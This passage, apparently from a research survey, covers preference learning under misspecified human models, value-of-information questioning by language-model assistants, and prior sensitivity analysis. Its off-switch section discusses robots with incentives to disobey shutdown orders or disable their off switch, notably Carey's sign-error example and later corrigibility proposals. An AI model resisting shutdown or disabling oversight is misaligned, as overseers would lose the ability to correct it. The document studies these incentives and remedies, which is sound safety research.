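With plenty of data, the learner picks the θ̃ that fits best, so the misfit at θ̃ is no larger than the misfit at θ*, which is the KL divergence on the right. Because of the curvature, the misfit must grow by at least c/2 times the squared distance from θ̃, so θ* must be close to θ̃ if the misfit at θ* is small. The bound does not shrink as the number of demonstrations grows, so more data from the same person will not remove the error.

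For a logistic comparison, the curvature is zero in every direction of w that the query does not test. So with several features, no single comparison satisfies the condition, and the argument holds only for a set of queries that together test every direction.

In the experiments, Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated how random a gridworld (a task on a grid of squares) was, or who cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, they simulated people who misjudged the controls or were still learning them. In every case, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

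They also collected landing attempts from 10 real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. They trained a program to imitate these people, then gradually changed the learner's model of the human from a near-optimal pilot towards the imitation. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model got closer to the imitation.

These tests favour the learner in two ways. Each had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, so the learner could not attribute the effect of one feature to another. Each dataset in the Lunar Lander tests also had 10,000 observations, far more than a user would provide in an interview. The results support improving response models, but they don't show how much error a learner with many weights and ten questions can tolerate.

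Later work suggests that some error will always remain. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to change how people answer so that their answers fit the preference model better. It argues that even a better model will miss individual differences and influences that are hard to describe. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the usual noisy-choice model fits a person exactly only if she has perfect estimates of how good each action is, which someone who is still learning lacks. Even if she eventually acts well, her behaviour need not reveal how she ranks the actions she avoids. Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives mathematical conditions for how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward is wrong.

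### Options the user never considered

A response model also assumes a choice set, the options the user had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

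One study tested five kinds of error in four simulated gridworlds, where a person demonstrates a route to a goal past patches of lava. Regret here is the reward the robot loses by assuming the wrong choice set instead of the right one. Each average covers 24 cases.

| Options the robot assumes | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
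| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The regrets in the top two rows cancel because swapping the real and assumed sets turns one kind of error into the other and reverses the sign of the regret. The robot tended to be overconfident when it assumed too few options and underconfident when it assumed too many.

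In the bottom row, the person's choice can be the worst of the options the robot considers. For example, a person who has only bad routes picks the least bad one, which is long and crosses lava. If every alternative the robot considers is shorter and safer, it infers that the person likes lava and delay, when in fact they dislike both. Such cases are rare but produce high regret. The largest regret was 24.7, and that case alone accounts for half of the average.

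Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume a large choice set, which makes the worst kind of error less likely. Their example of a realistic human bias shows a limit of this advice. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed that she had also considered a safer route that did not end there. The choice set the robot assumed was therefore too large, and the regret was 0.666.

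In a comparison, the choice set is usually clear because the learner supplies both options. But a prior built from demonstrations or past purchases can still rest on a wrong assumption about which options were available. For example, a customer whose booking site never displayed the cheap fares will look like someone who cares only about time.

### When the learner can act without asking

So far, a learner that stopped too early made a poor recommendation. The stakes are higher if it can act before the user can object. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation with a robot considering an action worth U to the user. The robot aims to maximize the user's utility, but only the user knows U, and the robot has just a belief about it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and let the user either allow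 it or switch the robot off.

A perfectly rational user allows the action only if U is positive, so deferring to her never lowers the expected value, for the same reason that the value of information is never negative. Deferring is strictly better than acting alone if the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U. If its prior excludes negative values, the robot gains nothing by deferring.

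With a Gaussian belief of mean μ and standard deviation σ, and μ above zero, acting alone is worth μ. Deferring is worth the average of U over the cases where U is positive, with the other cases counted as zero. The difference is

σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ)

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian quantity is below x. The original game has no consultation cost. The last column subtracts one of 0.05, with μ = 1 throughout.

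| σ | Chance that the action is harmful | Value of deferring | After a cost of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 0.346 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 | −0.046 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 | −0.050 |

At this cost, the learner consults the user only if σ is above about 0.85. If it starts with σ = 1, three answers about U, each with an assumed noise of standard deviation 1, reduce σ to 0.5. If its estimate of U is still 1, it will then act alone. In this Gaussian model, the fall in σ depends only on the number of answers and the assumed noise, so a learner that misreads every answer becomes confident as fast as one that reads them correctly.

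User error also weakens the case for deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a logistic model in which the user allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)), in the notation used so far. They show that the value of deferring is then

σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(override)

where the slope is the rate at which the probability of permission rises with U, and an override is a decision against the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what overrides would cost if they were as random as lightning. The other term is the benefit from overrides that respond to U.

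With μ = σ = 1, the value of asking falls from 0.083 for a perfect user to about zero for a user with β = 2, who wrongly blocks an action worth 1 about 12 per cent of the time. At β = 1, the value is −0.13, so the robot acts alone even if asking is free. Acting alone can be appropriate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

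A designer might respond by making the robot more uncertain. In the simulations, this strengthened its incentive to defer. But the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true uncertainty, and exaggerating that uncertainty made the robot less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### Carey's objection

The case for deferring assumes that the robot's model of the user is sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that an off switch should work even when the model is wrong. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.)

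In Carey's example, continuing is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the robot either gains 2 or loses 50. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot would disobey an order to shut down, even though the order is evidence about θ, because it calculates that continuing is worth at least 2 whatever θ is, while shutting down is worth 0.

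In 5 per cent of cases, the error coincides with θ = 1, and these cases contribute −2.5 to the expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the user does. If the designer instead hard-codes the robot to obey shutdown orders, the user can achieve an expected value of 0.9.

Hard-coding shutdown fails if the robot can avoid situations where the user could switch it off. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working correctly. Another remedy gives the robot exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the robot's expected reward, but fails if avoiding the switch slightly raises it.

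Carey says that a wrong prior would cause the same problem with only a trivial change to the example. That is true of a prior that excludes θ = 1, but a prior that includes it has to be extreme to cause the problem. If the robot calculates the reward correctly and believes that the user gives one wrong order in 200, a shutdown order multiplies the odds of θ = 1 by 199. The robot will then disobey only if its prior probability of θ = 1 was below about 1 in 5,000. The objection is therefore strongest for errors that no order can correct, such as the reversed sign.

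Carey also considers a safeguard that Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017. The robot obeys every order for an initial period and checks how well its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it defers to the user from then on. Checks of this kind catch only errors that make the user's behaviour hard to predict. A robot that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one may record both as the same action, predict the user's orders perfectly, and then keep choosing the bad one. Bobu and colleagues' robot had a similar weakness when it mistook avoiding a person for avoiding a laptop.

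### Replies and further conditions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left misspecified models to future work. They also warned that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of such a source as a condition for deference, alongside calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational user, and accepts Carey's point that the result can fail if the prior is wrong.

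*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that even with a correct model and a perfectly rational user, a robot may have an incentive to disable its off switch when it and the user each see only part of the situation. The user may then block a good action because she lacks information that the robot has.

One response is to keep relying on uncertainty and choose the prior more carefully. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that an AI defers to an imperfectly rational user only if it is uncertain. The paper leaves open whether designers can use knowledge of human preferences to build priors that favour deferring.

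Other researchers separate obedience from the estimate of what the user wants. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to modify any goal so that an agent accepts shutdown orders and neither prevents nor causes them. The agent doesn't need to be uncertain about the user's preferences or even try to satisfy them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that, for a broad class of problems, no single reward function can meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction. It proposes separate rewards in strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task.

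Under such an ordering, an error in the task reward could not outweigh a shutdown order. This would address Carey's sign error if the safety rewards were correct. A preference learner built this way would have to consult the user about certain actions no matter how small σ became, but the designer would have to specify those actions correctly in advance.

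## What do experiments with language-model assistants show?

A user who types "book a flight to London" leaves out the budget, the departure time and whether a layover is acceptable. A language-model assistant can guess these details or ask about them. Such a request has no predefined reward weights, so in several recent experiments the language model supplies estimates of what the user wants, and a surrounding program decides whether a question is worth the query cost.

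### Where the assistant gets its inputs

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the one-step rule in four steps:

1. The language model states a probability for each intention on a fixed list, such as the 15 diseases a patient might have.
2. For each candidate question, the model predicts how a user with each intention would answer.
3. The program adds the question and each possible answer to the conversation, and the model states its probabilities again.
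4. The program calculates each question's value of information minus a fixed cost, then asks the best question or acts.

Many requests don't come with a list of possible meanings. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built the assistant REVOIR for such cases. The model writes up to five interpretations of the request and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Dividing each score by the total gives that interpretation's probability.

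| Input | Dong and colleagues | REVOIR | What stays hidden in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Stated probabilities over a fixed list | Scores for interpretations that the model writes | Why it favours some intentions and never thinks of others |
| Response model | A predicted answer for each intention | One simulated reply for each interpretation | Why it expects that reply |
| Payoff | Set by the designer in the guessing tasks, such as 10 for a correct diagnosis | The model's own score for its draft answer | What the model counts as a good answer |
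| Query cost | A fixed amount per question | A charge for messages over a word limit | Nothing |

A designer can log every number in the two middle columns, but cannot set the prior as directly as one can set a Gaussian's mean and variance. In REVOIR, the prior mostly takes effect through the choice of interpretations. An interpretation the model never writes down has zero probability, although the model can add new ones after each answer.

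The scoring also limits how confident REVOIR can become. A score of 5 means the conversation neither supports nor contradicts an interpretation. If one interpretation scores 10 and four others score 5, the first gets a probability of only 0.33.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant by trial and error to ask useful questions. The assistant never states a belief, and its questions have no explicit cost. Its equivalent of a prior is in the network's weights, and the only way to examine it is to see what the assistant guesses when it cannot ask questions.

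### Beliefs that break Bayes' rule

A Bayesian learner's current probabilities equal the average of its possible updated probabilities, weighted by how likely it considers each answer. The probabilities a language model generates after each simulated answer are not guaranteed to average out this way.

The booking example shows how overreacting to an answer can do harm. At p = 0.95, the answer "money" should lower the belief in "time" to 0.68, and asking is worth nothing. If the model instead lowers it to 0.10, the program calculates an expected payoff of 9.81 from asking and 9.5 from booking at once, so the question appears to be worth 0.31. If the assistant asks and follows the answer, its expected payoff is actually 9.0, before the query cost.

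Logged values can reveal such errors. In an example animal-guessing game from Dong and colleagues, there are 100 possible animals and a correct guess is worth 1. If the most likely animal has probability m, guessing immediately is worth m. A question with three possible answers ("yes", "no" and "maybe") leads to at most three different guesses, each with a probability of at most m, so asking it first raises the expected value to at most 3m, a gain of at most 2m. The program valued a question at the start of the game at 0.26, which requires m to be at least 0.13, but the model's stated confidence at that point was 5 per cent. The two figures come from different prompts, so they don't prove that the beliefs were inconsistent, but a designer could run this check automatically.

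Dong and colleagues also tested calibration, meaning whether intentions that the model gives, say, a 70 per cent probability are right 70 per cent of the time. The models were reasonably calibrated on animals and less so on diagnoses. The test covers only the most probable intention in each case. It does not measure the rest of the distribution or how the distribution shifts after an answer, which also affect the value of a question.

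### Swapping the model

Changing the language model can change what an assistant asks even if the prompts and the program stay the same. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, measured this with 11 open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. They paired each of 142 short arguments with 71 objectives and asked each model whether the argument was worth pursuing for that objective. They scored each pair by the probability the model gave to the word "Yes".

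Correlations between pairs of models' scores mostly lay between 0.20 and 0.60. One argument, that a multi-party system makes it harder to pass policies, scored 0.84 or above with all 11 models for the topic it was written about. For the objective "we should oppose collectivism", the largest Llama model gave it 1.00 and the largest Qwen model gave it 0.00. An assistant that followed up every argument scoring above 0.5 would pursue this one if it used the Llama model and drop it if it used the Qwen model.

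De Lima and Yang warn that the scores are not necessarily calibrated across models, so a threshold tuned on one model may not suit another. The scores also mix beliefs, payoffs and whatever else affects the model's answer. The test had no query cost or final decision, so it shows that the models disagree, but not which would serve a user better.

### What changes when the cost changes

Dong and colleagues varied the query cost. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing a patient from real doctor-patient chats, predicting which of three flights a user would prefer, and shopping from an incomplete request. A correct animal guess was worth 1, and a correct diagnosis was worth 10. In the table, success is the share of correct guesses in the first two tasks and the average reward in the others.

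| Model and task | Questions at a cost of 0.01 | Questions at a cost of 0.05 | Success at 0.01 | Success at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, animals | 11.8 | 11.5 | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1, diagnosis | 8.1 | 8.0 | 78% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1, flights | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1, shopping | 3.0 | 1.7 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gemini, animals | 8.5 | 4.2 | 28% | 15% |
| Gemini, diagnosis | 7.6 | 7.0 | 55% | 50% |
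| Gemini, flights | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Gemini, shopping | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The small effect on diagnosis makes sense, because even the higher cost is only 0.5% of the payoff. The animal game result is harder to explain, because the higher cost halved the number of questions Gemini asked but barely changed the number GPT-4.1 asked, even though both models had the same rules and payoffs. The response to a cost therefore depends on the model's stated beliefs.

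The same runs show what happens when the assistant assumes the wrong cost. On flights with GPT-4.1, the assistant that assumed 0.01 would still have come out ahead at a true cost of 0.05, with a net reward of 0.28 against 0.25 for the one that assumed 0.05. It may have gained from asking more than a one-step rule recommends. In the guessing tasks with Gemini, the correct assumption was better. At a true cost of 0.01, the assistant that assumed 0.05 scored 6.0 and the one that assumed 0.01 scored 7.4. (The score combines ten animal games with one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20.)

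In a wider sweep with Gemini on these two guessing tasks, Dong and colleagues found a limit of the method. They compared it at five query costs with the best of several simpler rules, chosen after trying nine settings.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best simpler rule | What that rule was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Stop at 90% confidence |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Stop at 90% confidence |
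| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Ask five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Stop at 50% confidence |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Ask nothing |

The value-of-information rule needs no retuning when the query cost changes, whereas the best simpler rule depends on the cost. This is an advantage up to a cost of 0.05, but at 0.20 the assistant would have done better by never asking. A one-step learner asks only when its expected gain exceeds the cost, so its beliefs must have led it to overestimate the value of the answers.

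The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Another table in the same paper lists lower scores for the rule with the same model and tasks, 7.38 at a cost of 0.01 and 4.05 at 0.05. With GPT-4.1 at a cost of 0.01, a fixed schedule of 20 questions per animal and 10 per diagnosis scored 14.40, slightly more than the rule's 14.14.

### Value of information against information gain

REVOIR allows a cleaner comparison of acquisition rules because Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also built REIGN, a version that forms beliefs and penalizes messages in the same way but chooses questions by information gain.

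They tested both on ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. A language model played the user, and another call to the same model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The user sets a word limit for each message. Messages within the limit carry no penalty, and the penalty for longer ones rises to 1 at twice the limit. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

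| Word limit (assistant / user) | REVOIR: questions | REVOIR: correctness | REIGN: questions | REIGN: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 50 | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| 200 / 100 | 4.0 | 0.544 | 5.3 | 0.540 |
| 300 / 150 | 5.2 | 0.550 | 8.2 | 0.529 |
| 400 / 200 | 5.6 | 0.553 | 9.1 | 0.536 |

Both assistants asked more questions when the limit was looser. REIGN's extra questions didn't consistently make its answers more correct, because it kept asking about differences between interpretations even when resolving them didn't improve the answer. It had the same weakness as the learner that asked about seats when the airline would assign them.

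The gains in correctness are small. The model scored 0.495 without asking any questions and 0.619 when it was given the right answer and only rephrased it. ReAct, a standard prompting method in which the model writes out its reasoning before each step, scored 0.541 after 3.8 questions, almost the same as REVOIR after 4.0. Generating 20 ReAct responses and choosing among them raised the score to 0.564 after 5.6 questions, which beat every REVOIR setting but took more than three times as much computation. The evidence that REVOIR saves questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it gives better answers.

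Whether those savings matter depends on how heavily each question is penalized. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each question and picked every method's best setting for each penalty. REVOIR came first when the penalty was above 0.008 points of correctness per question and second when there was no penalty.

### When the user can correct the answer

In another version of the test, the user could reject an answer and explain what was wrong, so acting also provided information. REVOIR includes this information in the value of acting. It estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the probability of its leading interpretation. Greater uncertainty therefore increases the estimated information from acting as well as from asking.

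When the user could make corrections, REVOIR's questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0 at the tightest word limit, but the user also made 1.25 corrections on average, so total interruptions rose slightly. At the loosest limit, questions fell from 5.6 to 2.6, and total interruptions fell to 3.9. REIGN still asked 8.5 questions, and its user made 1.7 corrections.

More reasoning by the model did not have the same effect. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct asked very few questions once the model's reasoning effort was set above low, whether or not corrections were possible. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions of the film instead of asking a question. With that model, direct answers of this kind outscored all the methods that asked questions. The scoring did not penalise length, so it did not count the time a user would spend reading about the other three versions.

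### Changing the prior with examples

The experiment that came closest to testing an informed prior had a simulated robot cook for a user with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. The robot's score was the share of preferences it satisfied. REVOIR used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a tiny fixed cost of 0.0005 per question.

| Information in the prompt | Users in the example set | New users |
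|---|---|---|
| No example users | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| Descriptions of the example users | 58.8% | 56.0% |

In the first column of results, the examples included the user being served, so the second column is the fairer test. There, the examples added 6.5 points. Even without the examples, REVOIR did about as well as an assistant that always asked, with one eleventh as many questions. With them, it beat an assistant trained for the task, which scored 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues consider REVOIR to have been at a disadvantage in that comparison, because it had to ask everything before it started, whereas the trained assistant could ask while it worked.

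The new users came from the same benchmark as the examples, so the examples were likely to be relevant. The experiment didn't test misleading examples, which would be equivalent to a wrong prior.

### Questions that come too late

An assistant that works through a long task can also ask partway through. By then it may have done work that the answer makes useless. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as

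VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) · (1 − C(t))

where C(t) is the fraction of the actions up to time t that depend on the missing information. If half of them do, at most half of the original value remains. The formula assumes that the assistant can't undo those actions.

The experiment measured the loss by removing a piece of information from each task and supplying it at a chosen point in the run. This isolates the effect of timing, because the assistant doesn't have to notice the gap or write a good question. The experiment covered 84 tasks, four models and more than 6,000 runs, but did not vary a prior or a query cost. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Goal" means that the request left out what to produce, and "input" means that it left out which data to use.

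| Task and missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | In the request from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Using software tools, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Repairing code, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Repairing code, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

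In the tool tasks, information about the goal lost most of its value between 10 and 30 per cent of the way through. Information about the input started with less value and lost it more gradually. In code repair, even information that arrived 90 per cent of the way through was better than none, perhaps because an assistant can rewrite code. This contradicts the conclusion in Gulati and colleagues' summary that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Each row is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences between neighbouring cells mean little. In a third benchmark, simulated office work, the models failed so often that timing had no clear effect.

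Three of the models also ran 100 office tasks each in which they could ask a simulated user questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed fewer tasks, 3 per cent compared with 11 per cent. All three models now have successors, so these rates may not describe current assistants.

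These results mean that a learner that uses value of information is at a disadvantage if it postpones a question, even if the user would be just as willing to answer later. A one-step rule that compares asking now with finishing the task doesn't account for this, because it leaves out the option of working for a while and then asking.

### Simulated users and people

Nearly all these results come from simulated users. In many of the tests, the user is a language model that has seen the hidden intention and answers accordingly. Another language model can probably predict such a user's answers well, which makes the assistant's response model look better than it would with people.

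Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested one way a user might not fit REVOIR's response model. Their simulated user replied to one question in five with a remark such as "Just go with your best guess." In the version without corrections, REVOIR still gave the most correct answers. ReAct's answers got worse as these replies became more common. But these replies contain little information, so the simulated user is more like someone who answers at random than someone who consistently misreports what she wants.

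People also checked the simulated user by reading recorded conversations and judging whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They accepted 64 of the 71 answers the simulated user had accepted, but also 10 of the 18 it had rejected. Real users might therefore make fewer corrections than the simulation suggests. None of these people answered REVOIR's questions themselves.

The training study by Pranav M R and colleagues did test an assistant with people. They removed between 1 and 15 details from detailed descriptions of photographs, then rewarded the assistant, a small open-weight model called Qwen3-8B, for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. Instead of penalizing each question, they varied the simulated user's patience. A patient user answered every question, while an impatient one could stop at any point.

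When the user was patient and the model could ask one question for each missing detail, the original model recovered 28 per cent of the details and the trained model recovered 78 per cent. When neither could ask questions, they recovered 15 and 14 per cent. Training therefore improved the model's questions but left its guesses, its hidden prior, about as accurate as before. Training with impatient users gave no clear advantage, even when the test users were also impatient.

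When the trained assistants could decide when to stop, they asked too few questions. Depending on the training and the user, they obtained 0.5 to 4.8 fewer answers, and the share of details they recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower. During training, they had asked until they ran out of questions or the user stopped answering, so they never had to learn when to stop.

The researchers then recruited 76 people for a preregistered study, meaning they published the plan in advance. Each person tried to recreate six photographs, three with the original model and three with the version trained on patient users. The assistant kept asking questions until the person stopped or had answered 15.

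| Average per photograph | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity between the generated image and the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

With the trained assistant, people got closer to the photograph in less time and with fewer answers than with the original, but they read and wrote more words. The trained assistant would therefore do better if query cost were measured per question, though the original could do better if it were measured per word.

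The people also stopped for a different reason from the simulated users, whose patience was set at random before the conversation began. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have told the assistant enough. If so, the effective query cost depends on how useful the earlier questions were, and a fixed query cost can't represent that.

The study used a computer model to measure similarity and did not measure whether people were more satisfied. The assistant also had to elicit only details that each person could check at any time by looking at the target photograph. This is easier than learning what someone wants when they are still undecided.

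## How can one test whether a result depends on the prior or the cost?

Dong and colleagues tested how their assistants responded to a higher query cost by running them again at that cost. Such tests are called sensitivity analysis. Some methods repeat the run with a different prior or cost, while others are meant to avoid the work of repeating it.

### What to compare

A different prior or cost can change the next query, the number of queries, the final choice and the loss, which is how much worse the user fares by her true preferences. A test should record all four. Statisticians more often check posterior means, which can stay the same even when other results change. In the booking example, a learner that starts at p = 0.9 books the fast ticket without asking. A learner that starts at 0.5, asks and hears "time" also ends at 0.9 and books the fast ticket. But for users who care about money,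 the first learner always books the wrong ticket, while the second books the right one nine times in ten.

Changing the prior can also change a learner's beliefs without changing its decision. After the answer "money", a learner that started with a probability of 0.5 for "time" lowers it to 0.10, and one that started at 0.2 lowers it to 0.03, but both book the cheap ticket.

### Rerunning over a grid

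The most direct method is to pick several priors and several costs, run the learner on simulated users for every combination, and compare the outputs. The table shows this comparison for a one-step learner and a user who cares about money.

| Assumed probability of "time" | Average questions at a cost of 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 1.5 | Right bookings at a cost of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
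| 0.6 | 2.1 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1 | 89% |
| 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0 | 89% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

As the prior moves towards the wrong preference, the learner at first asks more questions, because it double-checks surprising answers, and then stops asking. A designer who tried only priors of 0.5 and 0.8 at a query cost of 0.5 would see the number of correct bookings barely change and might call the result robust.

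Jacobi, Kwok and colleagues (2023), in *Posterior Manifolds over Prior Parameter Regions*, make the same criticism of common practice in applied statistics. Researchers usually try two or three alternative priors, chosen ad hoc, and don't learn how the results change between them. In the paper's example, a success rate is estimated from two successes and one failure, using a prior whose two parameters act roughly like counts of imaginary earlier successes and failures. With the failure parameter at 5, raising the success parameter from 0.1 to 10 first increases the posterior variance and then reduces it, so two priors on either side of the peak can give similar variances.

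One proposed method fits a Gaussian process to the output as a function of the prior's parameters and uses an active learner to pick the next prior to try. This saves runs when the output varies smoothly. The number of questions asked changes in jumps, however, so a finer grid of priors is safer near a stopping threshold.

The range of the grid should reflect how far off the prior might be. If a designer set p at 0.8 because 80 of the last 100 customers cared about time, sampling error alone gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.72 to 0.88. This interval extends past 0.85, where the one-step learner stops querying at a query cost of 0.5. If new customers may differ from old ones, the range has to be wider.

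### Crossing assumed and true priors

A grid shows that the output changes, but not which prior serves users better. For that, the designer needs to vary the true prior separately from the assumed one. Let v(a, w) be what the learner earns on average, after query costs, when it assumes prior a and meets a user with weights w. If users really come from prior t, it earns

V(a, t) = E[ v(a, w) ], with w drawn from t

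and the loss from assuming a is V(t, t) − V(a, t). The learner never sees t, so t affects only how often each kind of user turns up. The designer can therefore simulate each assumed prior once, on a broad set of users, and obtain the result for every true prior by reweighting those users.

At a cost of 0.5, the one-step booking learner gives these results.

| Assumed probability of "time" | Earnings from a "time" user | Earnings from a "money" user | Loss if the true share is 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
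|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8.50 | 8.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 9.29 | 7.86 | 0.86 | −0.07 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.95 | 10.00 | 0 | 7.00 | 3.50 | 1.00 | 0 |

The negative entry is correct and results from the one-step stopping rule. When the true share is 50 per cent, a learner with the correct prior stops too early under this rule. A learner that wrongly assumes 80 per cent asks a second question after a surprising answer, so it earns slightly more. If the planner looked far enough ahead, no entry could be negative. A cross-table can therefore reveal a faulty stopping rule as well as a faulty prior.

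### Local derivatives

Rerunning a large learner hundreds of times may be too slow. A cheaper method asks how fast an output changes as the prior starts to move. Suppose the prior π(w | θ) has a parameter θ, such as its mean, and h(w) is any quantity of interest. The posterior mean of h is the integral of h times the likelihood times the prior, divided by the same integral without h. Differentiating this ratio gives

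d E[h | answers] / dθ = Cov( h(w), d log π(w | θ)/dθ | answers )

The covariance is under the posterior, so the learner can estimate it from posterior samples it already has. For one weight with a Gaussian prior of variance s², the derivative of the posterior mean with respect to the prior mean is the posterior variance divided by s². If answers have halved the weight's standard deviation, the derivative is 0.25, so raising the prior mean by 0.1 raises the posterior mean by about 0.025.

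In the booking example, let b be the belief in "time" after the answers. The formula becomes

db/dp = b(1 − b) / ( p(1 − p) )

At p = 0.5, after the answer "time", b is 0.9 and its derivative with respect to p is 0.36. A derivative describes only small changes in one direction at a time. The derivative of the final booking is zero almost everywhere, even just before the point where the booking changes, so this method suits beliefs and expected values better than choices.

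### Raising the prior to a power

A prior over many weights has many parameters to differentiate with respect to. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) uses a single number instead. It raises the whole prior to a power α, which strengthens the prior if α is above 1 and weakens it if α is below 1. For a Gaussian, this divides the standard deviation by √α. In the booking example, it raises the odds to the power α, so a prior of 0.8 becomes 0.94 with α = 2 and 0.67 with α = 0.5.

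The procedure needs no new run:

1. Take samples w₁, …, w_S from the posterior.
2. Give each sample the weight p(w_s)^(α−1), where p is the original prior density.
3. Compute Σ h(w_s) · weight_s / Σ weight_s, the estimate of h under the altered prior.
4. Repeat for several values of α near 1, and do the same with the likelihood in place of the prior.

The slope at α = 1, per doubling of α, is ln 2 times the posterior covariance of h with log p(w). This is the covariance formula applied to a change in the strength of the prior.

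Kallioinen and colleagues also measure how far each weight's whole posterior moves, on a scale from 0 to 1, and treat 0.05 per doubling as a sign of sensitivity. For a standard Gaussian, that is a shift in the mean of about 0.3 standard deviations. If a weight is sensitive to both the prior and the likelihood, the two probably conflict. If it is sensitive to the prior but much less so to the likelihood, the data contain little information about it. When a preference learner has asked only ten questions about fifteen weights, many of the weights are likely to fall into this second group.

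One of their examples shows a mistake that is also easy to make with reward weights, which is to use the same prior for variables on different scales. They predicted body fat from thirteen measurements and gave every coefficient a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1. The coefficient for wrist circumference had a prior sensitivity of 0.12, while no other exceeded 0.03. Wrist circumference has a variance of only 0.83, compared with 102.65 for abdomen circumference, so the same prior was far more restrictive for the wrist coefficient. After they rescaled the priors to the data, that coefficient moved from −1.45 to −1.86 and its prior sensitivity fell to zero. They caution against adjusting priors repeatedly until the warnings disappear.

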